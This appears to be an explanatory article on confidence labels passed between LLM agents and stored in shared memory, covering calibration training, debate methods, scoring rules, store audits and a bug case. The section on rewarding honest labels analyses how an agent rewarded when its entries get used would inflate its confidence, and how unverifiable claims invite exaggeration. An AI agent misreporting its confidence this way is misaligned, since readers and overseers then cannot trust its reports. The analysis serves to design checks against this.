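The apparent difficulty of a task is a poor substitute for a confidence label. The model in this experiment was highly uncertain on 78% of the questions marked easy, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones.

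The program that identified uncertain cases was right 70% of the time with the answer alone, 77% with a score, 79% with a description and 89% with data from inside the model. These figures are less impressive than they look, because 79% of the questions across the three difficulty levels were highly uncertain. If the test had the same mix, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have matched the one that read descriptions. The experiment's AUROC figures, which also favor descriptions over scores, don't depend on that mix.

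Even a perfectly calibrated probability can leave out what the reader needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. Each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever connector it knows about. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these probabilities, but they can settle the question by telling each other the connector types.

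Chu and Shen call the difference the reporting loss:

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Y is the outcome, S is what all the agents know, U is their private evidence and P is the set of probabilities they would report from it. H measures the uncertainty that remains about Y. In the connector example, the probabilities leave one bit of uncertainty and the facts leave none, so the loss is one bit.

In a harder version, the agents also had to compare capacities and temperature ratings. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that read the specifications got all 60 right. The task's rules made only 18 of the 64 possible combinations compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would have done about as well as combining the probabilities.

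Probabilities are enough when each agent's private evidence is independent of the others' once the truth and the shared evidence are given. The reader must then avoid counting the shared evidence several times. For n agents,

combined odds = product of the agents' odds / (odds from shared evidence)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose three agents all see the same inspection result, which makes a machine fault three times as likely as no fault. Each also has a private sensor reading that is right 70% of the time, and all three readings indicate a fault. Each agent's odds of a fault are 3 × 0.7/0.3 = 7. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343, or 99.7%, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds of about 38, or 97.4%.

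The rate limit could easily be a case like the connectors. Suppose A knows which of two account plans gets 600 requests a minute, and D knows which plan the project has. If each thinks the fact it lacks could equally be either plan, both would store "50% likely that we can use 600". Each should instead store the name of the plan it knows about and what it knows about that plan.

Storing every fact in one long entry can also cause errors. When Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 values, it found the right one in 22 of 25 cases. It was right in all 25 when it received only the value it had requested, or when it had more room to reason about the full table. A store should therefore let C retrieve each fact separately.

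### Training agents to send and use confidence

A developer who controls both the writer and the reader can train them to use a shared scale. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, present a method for this called MASCAL. Each agent completes its task and then writes a short analysis of how reliable its answer is. Software compares how strongly the model favors two designated tokens, H and L, as its next output, and turns the difference into a confidence:

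c = σ(z_H − z_L)

Here z is the model's raw score for each token, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Training rewards the agent for right answers and, separately, for a confidence c close to the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It also adjusts c directly towards that outcome. The researchers train the first agent, freeze it, and train the second on its reports. To teach the second agent to use the confidence, they measure how much each word of its output depends on having that number, and give the dependent words more weight in training.

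Fan and colleagues built all the agents from Qwen3-8B. In two set-ups, the agents searched for answers that required several documents, and the second agent received either one report or two. In the others, the second agent reviewed a finished answer to a logic or mathematics problem. The table shows accuracy.

| | Search, one report | Search, two reports | Logic review | Mathematics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
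| One trained agent | 50.5% | 50.5% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Trained team, no confidence | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| MASCAL | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| MASCAL, confidence marked unavailable | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| MASCAL, confidence replaced by random numbers | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

The last two rows show how much the second agent relied on the label. In the search tasks, hiding the label removed most of the gain over a team without confidence labels. In the review tasks, hiding it made little difference, so most of the gain there must have come from other effects of the training. The reviewer could judge the answer from the written solution, but random numbers in place of the label still misled it.

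The search result may overstate the label's value a little, because the second agent had learned to expect a number and then had to work without one. But the second agent's behavior is consistent with using the label, since it searched more when the first agent's confidence was low and revised more answers in the review tasks.

A poor confidence label can be worse than none. When Fan and colleagues left out the direct adjustment of c, accuracy with two reports fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% for the team without confidence labels. When the agents wrote their confidence as text, accuracy with one report was 50.0%. In the logic task, the first agent's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The method therefore depends on access to the model's internal scores, which many commercial services don't offer.

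The trained agents also did better on longer chains not seen in training. On questions that required four steps, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 20.2%, and the Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.674 to 0.174. Labeling every answer with the average accuracy of 20.2% would have scored 0.161, so most of that improvement reflects lower confidence overall. The labels still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.756.

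In all these tests, the second agent received the report directly from a writer whose reports it had trained on. A stored entry may be rewritten several times before a different model reads it months later. MASCAL is good evidence that agents can learn to use confidence, but weaker evidence that they can do so when many unrelated agents share a store.

### Confidence in debates

Earlier work added confidence to debates, in which several models answer the same question and revise after reading one another's answers. The gains were mostly smaller. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, had GPT-4o-mini debate a second model and corrected each stated confidence before the other model saw it. When the second model was Llama 3.1 70B and the correction was Platt scaling, accuracy rose 3 to 5 points on each of four benchmarks.

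Some of that gain may come from how the system settled disagreements. It took the more confident model's answer when it had confidence scores and chose at random when it didn't. But the exchange itself also seems to have helped, because Llama's own final answers on one reasoning benchmark improved from 69.3% to 75.0%.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trains models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use each other's scores. Compared with a simple majority vote, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.1 to +6.2 points across six benchmarks and two small models, with a median gain of about 1.4.

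The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect a gain. In a simplified model of debate between identical agents, the expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. That expected belief rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are right more often. GPT-4o's labels on MMLU-Pro barely meet that second condition.

These methods don't transfer reliably to handoffs, as Fan and colleagues found when they tried both on their tasks. Lin and Hooi's method, which doesn't train the model itself, beat an untrained team without confidence by 3 to 6 points in three set-ups but lost by 8 points in mathematics. The trained debate method beat a trained team without confidence by 2 points in the search task with one report but lost by 4 to 8 points in the other set-ups.

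### Rewarding honest labels

MASCAL gives an agent that states confidence c a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score turned into a reward. It is a proper scoring rule, which means an agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence. A reward of 1 − |Y − c| would encourage exaggeration. The table shows the expected reward under each rule for an agent that believes a claim with probability 0.73.

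| Reported confidence | Squared distance | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.803 | 0.606 |
| 0.90 | 0.774 | 0.684 |
| 1.00 | 0.730 | 0.730 |

With squared distance, an exaggerated label adds (c − q)² to the agent's expected loss, where c is the label and q is the agent's true belief. With plain distance, the agent does best by claiming certainty whenever it thinks a claim is more likely true than false. The logarithmic score, which Chu and Shen use, is also proper and penalizes confident mistakes more severely, with an infinite loss for an agent that reports certainty and is wrong.

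A proper rule only works if the agent gains nothing else from a high label. Suppose a developer also rewards A when other agents use its entries, and that confident entries get more use. If this adds b × c to A's reward, and the developer scores only a share s of the entries, A's best report is

c = q + b/(2s)

up to a maximum of 1. With b = 0.1 and every entry scored, A would report 0.78 instead of 0.73. If the developer scored only one entry in four, A would report 0.93. Frequent checks therefore improve the labels on unchecked entries too.

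If nobody can ever check a claim, a bad label can't lower its writer's score. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose A knows an entry's reliability, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. C wants its trust to match that reliability, but A wants C's trust to be 0.1 higher. If C believed exact labels, A would add 0.1 to each of them, so C can't take them literally.

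In the most informative stable outcome, A can tell C only whether the reliability is below or above 0.3. C then sets its trust at the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3, A would like C's trust to be 0.4, and both options are 0.25 away from that, so A has no reason to misreport which side of the line an entry falls on. Any finer scale would give A a reason to exaggerate, so a scale from 0 to 100 would convey no more than the words "low" and "high". If A wanted C's trust to exceed the reliability by 0.25 or more, even those words would carry no information.

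This problem is small when agents share a goal, as agents that work for the same developer often do. It is more serious when agents from competing companies share a store, or when an agent's reward depends on how often others use its work. A link to the manual helps in both cases because C can use it to check A's claim.

### Auditing a store

Published benchmarks are unlikely to reveal whether a store's labels are any good. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, set out a broad evaluation of agent memory that covers performance, cost, privacy, user control and security. None of its listed goals concerns confidence labels, and it tests only memory that belongs to a single user. It also lists two goals for consolidation quality and integrity that its benchmarks don't yet cover. Developers therefore need to audit their own stores:

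1. Draw a random sample of entries in the form that readers receive, after any rewriting.
2. Hide the labels and check each claim against the best available source.
3. Plot the share of right entries by label, writer, age and number of handoffs.
4. Add an interval to each point to show the sampling error.
5. Shuffle the labels in a copy of the store and see whether agents behave differently.

In the second step, the auditor should answer three questions about each entry. Was the claim right when the writer recorded it? Is it right now? Does the stored text still match the original record? The auditor should record each answer separately instead of just marking the entry "wrong", because different errors need different fixes. If A misread the post, A's labels need correcting. If the provider has changed the limit, the store needs expiry dates. If a summary dropped "paid accounts", the consolidation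 step needs fixing.

Low labels are often rare, so a simple random sample may contain too few of them. In the audit of A, only 35 of the 200 entries had them. If the auditor had checked 100 entries of each kind and found the same rates of 73% and 57%, chance alone would produce such a gap about 2% of the time instead of 7%. To estimate A's overall accuracy from such a sample, the auditor must restore the true proportions:

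0.825 × 73% + 0.175 × 57% = 70%

The plain average would be 65%, which is too low because it gives low-labeled entries too much weight.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of accuracy. If 73 of 100 entries are right, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 81%. If 292 of 400 are right, it runs from 68% to 77%, so halving the width takes about four times as many checks. Splitting the sample widens the intervals. If the auditor sorts 100 entries by number of handoffs into four groups of 25 and finds 18 right in one group, the interval for that group is 52% to 86%.

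The plots can also mislead when two factors are correlated. Older entries have usually been through more handoffs, so a fall in accuracy after four handoffs may only reflect the entries' age. Comparing entries of similar age helps separate the two. The same audit can supply the data for correcting each writer's labels.

### Testing whether labels change behavior

Accurate labels are no use if agents ignore them. To test whether agents use the labels, a developer can run the same tasks on three copies of the store: one with the original labels, one with the labels shuffled among entries, and one with no labels. Agents vary from run to run, so the developer should also repeat the tasks with the original labels to see how much behavior changes by chance.

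| Effect of shuffling | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents act the same | They ignore the labels, or nearly all the labels are alike |
| Agents act differently, but no worse | The labels influence agents without helping them |
| Agents make more mistakes | The labels contain useful information, and agents use it |

Shuffling the labels is a cleaner test than replacing them with random numbers, as was done for MASCAL. Those numbers were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they averaged 0.5, and an agent accustomed to mostly high labels would have become more doubtful overall. Shuffling keeps the average the same and changes only which label goes with which entry. If the claims contain words such as "may", the developer should remove those words in a separate test, because agents might react to the wording and not to the number.

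### A trust formula that never had an effect

Labels can also fail because of a fault in the software that uses them. The developers of *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* wanted their system to forget facts from less trusted authors sooner. It was supposed to forget each fact at the rate

λ × (1 + κ(1 − τ))

where λ is the normal rate, τ is the trust in the author, from 0 to 1, and κ sets how much trust matters. Because the software couldn't find the authors, it used τ = 1 for every fact, and the formula then gives exactly λ. The code never produced an error, so nothing looked wrong.

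A second fault affected the component that learns how far to trust each source. The component had recorded 629 observations about 37 sources, and every observation had the neutral value of 0.5. All the sources still had their starting trust of 0.5, although the rising number of observations made the system look as if it was learning.

The neutral values also did harm, because the system treated them as evidence that a source was average. For a new source, one real success would raise trust from 0.5 to 0.667. After 200 neutral observations, the same success would raise it only to 0.5025. A store should therefore record a missing value, not 0.5, when it has no evidence.

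The developers found the faults with two simple checks. The first tests whether any learned value has moved from its starting point. The second tests whether the data a rule needs is where the rule looks for it. At first, the second check wrongly reported an easy repair because it found a table with authors, but that table covered only 70% of the facts.

The developers also tested a repair to a fault in a related component, which learns which search methods work best. Before the repair, 120 simulated searches changed none of its estimates. After it, all 82 estimates in use changed. In a third run, also with the fault repaired, the agent's later actions had nothing to do with the search results, and no estimate changed. A change in that run would have meant that the system was learning from evidence that didn't exist. In the developers' own store, all 165 estimates were still at their starting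 values after the repair, because real use had not yet produced any informative feedback.

A developer can run a similar test on any rule that uses trust or confidence by setting one author's trust to zero in a copy of the store and changing nothing else. If the system still ranks, keeps and uses that author's entries exactly as before, the rule isn't working.
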